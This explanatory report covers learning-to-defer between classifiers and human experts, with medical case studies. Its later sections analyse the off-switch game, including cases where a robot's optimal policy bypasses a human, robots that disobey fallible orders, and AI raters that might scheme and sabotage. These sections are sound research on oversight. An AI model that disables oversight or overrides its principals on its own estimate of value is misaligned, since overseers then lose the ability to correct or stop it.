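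For example, a classifier might have a confidence of 0.80 on each of four equally common types of scan. The radiologist's accuracy on the four types is 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, respectively.

| How the rejector groups the types | Average accuracy of the radiologist | Decision | System error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0.775 | keep all | 0.20 |
| 0.95 with 0.60, and 0.85 with 0.70 | 0.775 and 0.775 | keep all | 0.20 |
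| 0.95 with 0.85, and 0.70 with 0.60 | 0.90 and 0.65 | defer the first group | 0.15 |
| Each type separately | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 | defer the first two | 0.15 |

Two groups do as well as four if they are chosen well, but no better than one if they are chosen badly. The rejector only needs to separate the types on which the radiologist's accuracy is above 0.80 from those on which it is below. If her accuracy crosses 0.80 in many places, however, the rejector needs many groups.

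A rejector that takes only x as input also has to separate inputs on which the classifier's confidence differs. Giving it the classifier's output solves this problem. Madras and colleagues did this in 2018, but most later systems do not. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend it for all these systems.

The theorem treats the classifier's confidence score as its actual chance of being right, so the resulting rule can fail to defer cases that it should. Suppose the classifier assigns 0.80 confidence to every scan in a group, but it is always right on half of them and right 60% of the time on the other half. Its confidence is calibrated for the group. If the radiologist is right on 70% of each half, the theorem's best rejector defers nothing and the system errs on 20% of the scans. Deferring the harder half would lower the error to 15%. The designer therefore has to look for differences in the classifier's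 accuracy as well as in the expert's.

### The error that more data cannot remove

Some differences in the expert's accuracy depend on side information, which the rejector can't use to form groups. At a given input, let a(z) be the expert's accuracy when the side information is z, and let c be the classifier's accuracy. A rejector that can't see z loses

E_z[max(a(z), c)] − max(E_z[a(z)], c)

compared with one that can. In the earlier example of patients who bring old medical records, the first term is 0.66 and the second is the classifier's 0.60, so the loss is six percentage points.

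This formula does not depend on the number of training cases. With a few dozen cases, the designer might estimate the doctor's average accuracy at 0.65 and defer by mistake. With a million, the estimate would be close to the true 0.58, and the system would keep the cases. The six points would remain, because they come from handling patients with and without records the same way.

### A test for expert information

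*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for whether an expert has useful side information. The null hypothesis is that the expert's answer M and the outcome Y are independent given the input X. The accuracy ceiling derived earlier rests on the same condition, so when it holds, the expert cannot beat the Bayes-optimal classifier on any input.

Comparing an expert's accuracy with an algorithm's doesn't show whether the expert has information that could improve the algorithm's predictions. Alur and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is the sum of X, which both can see, and U, which only the expert can see. Suppose that X is 10 or −10, U is 1 or −1, and there is no noise. An algorithm that predicts X is always off by 1. The expert adds only the signs of X and U, predicting 2 when the outcome is 11 and 0 when it is 9, and is always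 off by 9. But adding the sign of U to the algorithm's prediction would eliminate its error.

Their procedure, ExpertTest, has four steps:

1. Find L pairs of cases whose inputs are as similar as possible.
2. In each pair, swap the expert's two answers with probability one half, leaving the outcomes where they are.
3. Repeat this K times to create K artificial datasets.
4. Count how often the expert's loss on an artificial dataset is lower than on the real one, breaking ties at random.

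If the expert knows nothing beyond X, swapping the expert's answers within a pair should remove errors about as often as it adds them. For yes-or-no decisions, a swap changes the number of errors only in pairs where both the outcomes and the expert's answers differ. Suppose there are ten such pairs, each with one patient who needed admission and one who didn't, and the doctor admitted the right one in nine of them. Random swaps would do at least as well as the doctor in only 11 of 1,024 arrangements, or about 1% of the time.

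The guarantee is weaker when the inputs in a pair are merely similar, since the expert may then treat the two cases differently because of X. If the test rejects at level α, its false-alarm probability is at most

α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1).

ε measures how far the most uneven pair is from a fair coin flip when only X influences the expert. With α = 0.05 and K = 999, the bound is 0.051 when the paired inputs are identical. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.001, it rises to 0.146. More pairs make it easier to detect real expertise but loosen this bound.

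### Gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to the admission decisions mentioned earlier, for emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, the standard risk score with nine inputs, was highly competitive with the physicians and arguably more accurate. The test still gave strong evidence that the physicians used information missing from those inputs.

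Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* by looking for the patients on whom this information helps. Their first analysis took a random 2,893 of the dataset's 3,617 patients and divided them into 669 groups, each with identical values on all nine inputs. No algorithm limited to those inputs can distinguish between patients in the same group, so any correlation within a group between admission and later adverse events has to come from something else the physician knew, or from chance.

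The 669 groups averaged only about four patients each, and a result in any one group would need a p-value below about 0.00007 to remain significant after the standard correction for multiple tests. Alur and colleagues could therefore show that physicians add information on average, but had too little data to say for which patients.

Pooling all patients with the same risk score gave larger groups, which made an effect easier to detect. Physicians' decisions remained informative at most score values, including 6 to 11 and those just above and below the recommended admission threshold of 2. This is weaker evidence, though, because two patients can have the same score with different inputs, so a physician might simply be using the nine inputs better than the score does.

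The 2024 method lies between these extremes. The designer first chooses a class of feasible models, then looks for groups of patients within which no model in that class has more than a small covariance with the outcome. With decision trees at most three splits deep, more than 5,000 distinct patient profiles collapsed into seven groups. Physicians' judgements added information that no such tree could supply. Some of it could come from side information, and some from combining the nine inputs in ways too complex for a small tree. A larger model could eventually learn those combinations, but not the side information.

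Alur and colleagues acknowledge that historical hospital data also have a selective labels problem. A past decision can determine whether anyone records the outcome, for instance if a patient who was sent home never returns.

### Information alone does not justify deferral

A physician's decisions can correlate with outcomes within a group of patients and still produce more errors than a program's. Take 100 patients with the same score, of whom 10 will have an adverse event. A physician admits 8 of those 10 and 20 of the other 90. Her decisions are informative, with a correlation of about 0.39 with the outcomes, but she makes 22 errors, while a program that sends everyone home makes 10. A deferral rule that counts errors would therefore assign the whole group to the program.

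Unequal losses can reverse this conclusion. If a missed event has a loss of 10 and an unnecessary admission has a loss of 1, sending everyone home gives a total loss of 100 and admitting everyone gives 90. The physician's two missed events and 20 unnecessary admissions give 40, so the system should defer. The bleeding score is meant to be highly sensitive, which suggests that missed events matter more in this setting. A hospital would have to set these losses before using the test's result to decide who should answer.

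Alur and colleagues use their seven groups to build rules of this kind, choosing for each group whether to ask a physician or rely on the score. In Theorem 4.1's terms, this is a rejector with seven groups. But the method groups cases that the models cannot distinguish, so the physician is not guaranteed to be better throughout one group and worse throughout another.

### Average superiority in real comparisons

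Alur and colleagues cite a literature going back to 1954 in which even very simple formulas often predict better on average than human experts. Evidence about particular kinds of case is harder to find and looks less one-sided. In the 2019 retinal study, doctors kept an advantage on about 5% of the photographs. The bleeding data show that physicians can have information missing from a score that is as accurate as they are. Neither result establishes pointwise dominance by the algorithm, though it came close on the retinal images.

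In studies of AI advice, a person sees the model's output before making the decision, so the result depends on how well people use advice, whereas in learning to defer the expert answers alone. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study in which a better model made the human-AI team perform worse, and another in which people did better when the model's stated confidence was too high or too low than when it was accurate. These findings are a reason for caution about giving advice, but they are weak evidence about err_expert(x), because a radiologist who tends to ignore good advice may still be the right person to receive a deferred scan.

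### Experts whose accuracy changes

Even a correct estimate of the expert's accuracy can go out of date. Mou and colleagues draw on a 2021 analysis of 117,402 radiology reports, which compared residents' preliminary reports with the final versions reviewed by senior staff. The two versions generally became less similar during the working day, with a partial recovery around midday that was smaller towards the end of the week.

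Mou and colleagues also examined CIFAR10H, in which 2,571 online workers each labelled 200 images in sequence. Only 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of the session to the second. They chose three of these 18 as models for their simulated experts. The first was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. The second briefly dropped to about 15% accuracy and recovered. The third improved early on, declined in the second half and then partly recovered.

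Their main system uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier cases forward to the next one. At each step, it receives the features of the new image and whether the expert's most recent observed answer was right. From these it computes the deferral score for the time-dependent rule. A simpler version learns a separate deferral score for each of the 50 positions in a sequence and receives no feedback. The system accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

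| System | Sharp decline | Brief lapse | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Separate score for each position | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network with feedback | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Both new systems were more accurate than either the classifier or the expert alone. They deferred more while the expert was doing well and less when the expert's accuracy fell.

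The simulated expert's chance of being right depended only on the position in the sequence, whereas real people find some images harder than others. Mou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the three workers' actual answers. The recurrent network beat ordinary learning to defer by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers from each worker, the 95% interval for the smallest gain ran from −0.3 to 1.9, so this gain may be due to chance.

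The benefit for a typical expert is probably smaller, since fewer than 1% of the workers declined this much. The chest X-ray experiment also suggests a smaller benefit. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of decline from the residents' reports and scaled it to the accuracy range of three individual radiologists. The changes were too small to alter the deferral decisions over the week, so the researchers amplified them. With the amplified changes, the recurrent network raised the average AUROC, a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.792 to 0.836. They describe the set-up as a stress test rather than an estimate of how radiologists perform.

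Most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern over time. When the expert followed the same pattern as in training, withholding all feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from that pattern. During an unexpected drop of 15 percentage points lasting five images, feedback added 0.58 points for the worker with the sharp decline.

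### When deferral stops, so does the evidence

A system finds out whether the expert was right only when it defers a case. The recurrent network keeps receiving the last observed result until the next deferral, so if that result was an error and the system stops deferring, the network receives the same error each time. The learned timetable can still lead the system to defer again at an hour when the expert usually recovers, but not if the expert has improved for a new reason, such as extra training.

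Mou and colleagues tested something close to this by extending sequences beyond the 50 images used in training and changing the expert's accuracy for the last ten. When the expert modelled on the brief lapse became ten points more accurate, the recurrent network did 0.5 points worse than ordinary learning to defer. For the expert with gradual changes, it did 1.0 points better. Missing feedback may explain the first result, but the problem did not appear in the second. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when the expert recovers.

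The same problem can arise with an expert who was better all along. Suppose she is right on 80% of a certain kind of case and the classifier on 75%. There is a 26% chance that she gets three or fewer of her first five answers right. A designer who judges her on those five will then stop deferring to her on such cases, and will collect no new answers that could correct the mistake.

### The price of occasional checks

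A designer can keep collecting evidence by sending the expert a small random sample of the cases that would otherwise go to the model. Each check adds err_expert(x) − err_model(x) to the expected error and incurs any fee for the expert's time.

At stage 3 of the earlier example, the classifier errs on 18% of type C scans and the radiologist on 20%. A hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year has 20,000 of this type. If it sends her 5% of them as checks, she reads 1,000 a year and makes about 20 more errors than the classifier would. If further training lowered her error rate to 12%, she would make about 24 errors in 200 checks instead of 40. The hospital would reach 200 checks in ten weeks and could then start to notice the change. Deferring all type C scans to her would then prevent 1,200 errors a year. Ignoring fees, the checks are worthwhile if the chance of such an improvement, lasting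 a year after the hospital notices it, is above one in sixty.

Each check on type A would cause four times as many extra errors on average, because her error rate there is eight percentage points higher than the classifier's. These checks would also be less likely to change the decision. The hospital should therefore sample most heavily where the two error rates are close.

The hospital could also have the radiologist read the sampled scans but still use the classifier's answers. This adds no errors and takes only her time, although she may read less carefully if she knows her answer won't count. Either way, the hospital needs a reliable diagnosis for each sampled scan. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use the records to monitor individual workers, and they want the records used only for the deferral decision.

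### What online methods do

Online methods learn while the system is in use, so they have to determine how much checking is enough. The queueing system of Saketos and colleagues has the same problem, but it has to learn the model's accuracy instead of the expert's.

Their method assigns each query to one of K levels according to the model's confidence. For each level, it replaces the observed accuracy ĥ with a cautious lower estimate, the smallest value q ≤ ĥ that satisfies

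N · kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T,

where N is the number of reviewed queries at that level, T is the total number of queries the system will receive, and

kl(ĥ, q) = ĥ log(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) log((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q)).

The estimate is zero with no reviews and rises towards ĥ as N grows. Deferral at that level ends once the estimate passes the threshold set by the costs and the queue.

The closer the model's accuracy is to the threshold, the more reviews are needed. In the experiments, T was 100,000 and the highest possible threshold was 0.694. The lower estimate passes that threshold after about 70 reviews if the model is right on 95% of the reviewed queries at a given level, and after about 600 if it is right on 79%.

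Saketos and colleagues prove that the extra loss from learning grows roughly as K · log(T)/γ, where γ is the smallest non-zero gap between a level's accuracy and a deferral threshold. Without any assumption about γ, this loss grows no faster than √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can improve substantially on these rates in general.

These guarantees assume that the model's accuracy at each level never changes. Once the lower estimate is above the highest threshold, the method stops deferring queries at that level. N and the estimate then stay the same, so the method would not detect a later drop in the model's accuracy on those queries.

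For an expert of unknown accuracy, the corresponding precaution is to use a high estimate of her accuracy instead of a low estimate of the model's. If her accuracy may change, the estimate also has to become more uncertain as old results age, so that the system eventually checks again. Mou and colleagues point to another 2026 method, designed for experts whose availability and reliability can change from one round to the next. Because it learns only from the results of its own choices, it sometimes tries an expert who does not currently look best. Mou and colleagues suggest adding such occasional deferrals to their own system, which now resumes deferring only if its learned timetable or new inputs lead it to.

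## The rule read as deference to human overseers, 2017 to 2026

Researchers often present learning to defer as a safety measure as well as a way to reduce errors. Verma and Nalisnick open *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* by claiming that the method could make AI systems safer, because a system can pass a decision to a human who is more likely to take the correct action. In their example, a self-driving car that has low confidence on a winding road gives up control only if it predicts that the human will drive better. Mou and colleagues likewise write that the framework "enables safety" by assigning difficult or critical decisions to a human expert.

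The optimal rule supports only part of this claim, because it never defers a case just because it is difficult or critical. If the car would crash on an icy bend once in 10,000 trips and the driver would crash twice, the car keeps control, however dangerous the bend is. The human receives a case only when her expected error is lower than the model's, so she receives none if the model has the lower error on every case (pointwise dominance). Mou and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that moving cases from a tiring expert to the model can reduce human oversight if the model errs. They want experts to remain able to override the model, which the deferral rule does not provide for.

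### The off-switch game

A separate line of work concerns when a machine that could escape human control would accept it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering a single action, whose value to the human, U, the robot doesn't know for certain. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to maximise value for the human.

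Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action of value U. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows exactly the actions with positive value, so the first term becomes E[max(U, 0)], which is never smaller than max(E[U], 0). Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. But if the robot already knows U, waiting gains nothing, and any chance that the human misjudges the action makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a human who signals her preferences to the robot. If her rationality is limited, the robot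 leaves its off switch enabled only if some uncertainty remains.

### A worked case

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and the human misjudges it with probability ε, whichever it is. The machine's options have these expected values:

- acting: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2
- waiting: 0.6 · (1 − ε) − 0.4 · ε = 0.6 − ε
- switching itself off: 0

Waiting is best if ε is below 0.4, the machine's own chance of error if it acts. This is the optimal deferral rule when the labels are "good" and "bad". Each option is worth 0.6 minus its probability of a wrong choice, so the option with the lowest probability of error also has the highest value.

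If better evidence raises the machine's probability that the action is good to 0.95, the machine defers only if the person's error rate ε is below 0.05. It then no longer defers to someone who errs 10% of the time, although her judgement is no worse than before.

The match with the error-counting rule depends on equal stakes. If a bad action costs 10 instead of 1, acting is worth −3.4 and waiting is worth 0.6 − 4.6ε, so the machine waits only if ε is below about 0.13. With ε = 0.2, it switches itself off, even though she is less likely to choose wrongly than the machine is by either acting or switching off. The general-cost version of the 2020 rule covers this case.

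Her error rate may also change with the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. In the original example, ε reaches 0.4 when β is about 2.5. With the same β but possible values of +10 and −10, her error rate falls below 2%. This model favours deference because it makes people most reliable when the most is at stake. But someone who misunderstands what the action does would not become more accurate as the stakes rose.

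A designer could preserve deference by making the machine less certain than its evidence warrants, but like a reward for deferring, this leads to worse decisions. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.95, the designer sets the machine's estimate to 0.6, and the human errs 20% of the time. The machine waits, and the true expected value is 0.75, whereas acting would have been worth 0.90. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

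Learning to defer and the off-switch game differ in what happens when the machine doesn't defer. In learning to defer, the classifier answers one case and the hospital can still overrule it or stop using it, whereas in the off-switch game the machine has bypassed human control altogether. The game also lasts for a single decision, and the human's choice is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather information from those sources, and only then decide whether to act.

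### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and show that the best policy can bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, an AI assistant has code that would delete some files. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, refusing to run the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

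| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an expected value of 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the expected value rises to 1.75. With her policy held fixed, this follows from the deferral rule with general payoffs, because acting on legacy code is worth 1 on average and waiting −0.5, while acting on modern code is worth 0 and waiting 2.5. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, for an expected value of 2.

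Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human's observations add nothing to the machine's, some optimal policy never waits for her. This corresponds to the ceiling in learning to defer for an expert who sees only the input. Giving the human more information can also make the machine defer less. In learning to defer, by contrast, lowering the expert's error at every input can only enlarge the deferral region. The results differ because the human and the machine choose their policies together in the game, so better information for one can change what is best for both.

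### Obedience to a fallible person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot an order in every round. The robot doesn't know what she values but infers it from her orders, and it can disobey. Its autonomy advantage is how much more reward it is expected to earn by making its own choices than by following her orders, so a robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero.

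"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (2017) proves that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she is fallible, the robot eventually obeys only the orders that are best for her. A classifier in learning to defer can outperform the expert because it learns from true labels, whereas this robot can outperform the human by learning only from her imperfect orders. Suppose she gives nine orders about the same choice, each with an independent 70% chance of reflecting what she wants. A robot that follows the majority would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for one that obeys each order.

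All of this requires the robot to have a good model of what she might value. Suppose a robot that plans her meals has variables for taste and price but none for allergies. If she orders it to avoid a cheap peanut dish that she likes, the robot may treat the order as a mistake and ignore it. In simulations with ten actions, robots that lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

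Milli and colleagues propose a check for features missing from a robot's model. A robot that infers preferences in one common way should almost always obey the first order it receives if its model is adequate. The robot therefore follows all orders for an initial period and records how often its inferences would have matched them. If too few match, it keeps obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

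They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. In terms of the deferral rule, they worry that the machine may underestimate its own error in ways it cannot detect from its model. This justifies extra deference only while the model is likely to be wrong.

### When the human defines the right answer

The system loss assumes a true label Y that exists apart from the expert's answer M. A biopsy or the later course of the disease can settle the label for a scan, but someone's judgement may be the only way to settle whether a reply is too rude to send. If the overseer's verdict defines the label, M always equals Y, her error is zero, and deferring is optimal at every input.

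Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Human-AI Complementarity* to support keeping people involved in overseeing AI systems. They describe human preferences as a set of cases where people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI.

Even then, the rule can stop deferring when the classifier is certain of the overseer's verdict, so that deferring and deciding alone are tied, or when her time carries a fee. If the classifier predicts her verdicts with 97% accuracy and the fee is equivalent to 0.07 errors per case, the rule stops asking her, because the classifier's expected 0.03 errors per case are fewer than that.

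Her verdict may also be only a noisy report of what she wants. Suppose that on reflection she would choose option A on every case of a certain kind, but a random tenth of her quick verdicts say B. A classifier trained on many of these verdicts learns that A has a posterior of 0.9 and always answers A. Whether it beats her depends on what the designer records as the true label:

| True label | Her error | Classifier's error | Optimal rule |
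|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict she has just given | 0 | 0.10 | defer |
| A second, independent quick verdict | 0.18 | 0.10 | keep |
| Her considered judgement | 0.10 | 0 | keep |

Every row has the same person and classifier, but the rule always defers under one definition and never defers under the other two. The off-switch game uses the person's considered preference, since she can press the wrong button even though U measures her own preferences. In that game, deferring is always safe only if she always chooses what she wants.

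Jain and colleagues add that human values keep changing, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. In this report's terms, a person has side information about her own wishes, which gives the AI a lasting reason to defer to her. But this argument is a prediction rather than an experimental result, and it is weaker in familiar cases, where a classifier can learn from her past verdicts.

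Many oversight decisions also depend on both preferences and facts. For example, whether a program is acceptable depends on what its owner wants from it and whether it has a security flaw. The owner is the final authority on what she wants, but she can be wrong about the flaw.

### Checking a stronger model

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also tested deferral on an oversight task, judging whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The AI was better than people at this task on average. An AI rater searched the web, judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict. People recruited online gave each sentence an average of 5.5 ratings.

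Overall, the AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the majority of the human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was at most 0.62, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Deferring those sentences to the human majority raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose this threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones may be slightly smaller. The human raters were crowd workers rather than professional fact-checkers.

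Showing the human raters the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When the raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead a rater to always side with the AI, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved. If the rater only copies the AI's answers, both make the same errors and deferring gains nothing. The deferral rate would not reveal this, because the system could still send the rater every difficult case.

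With more practice, individual raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the same evidence then gave no significant benefit, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. Deferral without assistance still helped, with a combined accuracy of 90.3%.

All these comparisons depend on reference labels from higher-quality human raters. Nobody can supply such labels if a machine's work becomes too difficult to check. Suppose each case has two possible labels, and the overseer and the machine disagree on 20% of cases. Exactly one of them is right on each of those cases, so the machine's error rate could be anywhere from 20 percentage points below the overseer's to 20 points above it. Collecting more unlabelled cases would give a more precise estimate of how often they disagree but would not show who was right.

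If a designer uses the human overseer's verdicts as the labels, every disagreement counts as the machine's error and the rule always favours the overseer. Using the machine's verdicts has the opposite effect, so the choice of label settles the result in advance. Some tasks avoid this problem because the outcome becomes visible later, as when a program crashes or a patient recovers. For other tasks, the designer needs another way to establish the right answer before using the rule to choose between the overseer and the machine.

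### The price of deferring to a worse judge

Once the machine is better than the overseer on every kind of case, continued deference adds errors, as quotas and rewards do. If the machine errs on 2% of 10,000 decisions and the overseer errs on 5%, deferring to her on all of them adds 300 errors.

The counter-argument is that oversight also protects against faults that the loss does not measure. Jain and colleagues mention that AI raters might scheme, pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, and sabotage the ratings. People can do this too, but institutions have much more experience guarding against it in people. Jain and colleagues also suggest that a team of humans and AI may be harder to exploit than either alone, because an attack on the weaknesses of one may fail against the other.

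Let q be the probability that the machine has a hidden fault, D the damage the fault would do, measured in ordinary errors, and s the probability that the overseer would stop it in time. In this example, whose numbers are invented, the argument for deferring all 10,000 decisions holds only if q · s · D is greater than 300. With q = 0.001, D = 1,000,000 and s = 0.5, the expected benefit is 500, so she should keep the decisions. If s is only 0.2, the benefit is 200 and she should not.

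When the loss includes the fault in this way, the counter-argument becomes an application of the general-cost rule. Past cases may be of little help in estimating q, because a machine with a hidden fault could have answered all of them correctly. The value of s doesn't depend on whether the overseer judges individual cases better than the machine. A radiologist who reads scans less accurately than a program might still notice that it has begun to recommend one company's drug for everyone. But s can fall as machines become harder to understand, so this reason for deference also depends on human ability.

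She also doesn't need to answer every case to guard against such faults. Randomly checking 5% of the decisions would add 15 expected errors instead of 300, although it might miss a fault that appears only in rare cases. The power to override the machine or switch it off adds no errors until she uses it. Jain and colleagues expect that people's role may change in a similar way. Even if AI raters do all the rating during training, people may still provide judgements for training and evaluating those raters, or write the rules the raters follow.
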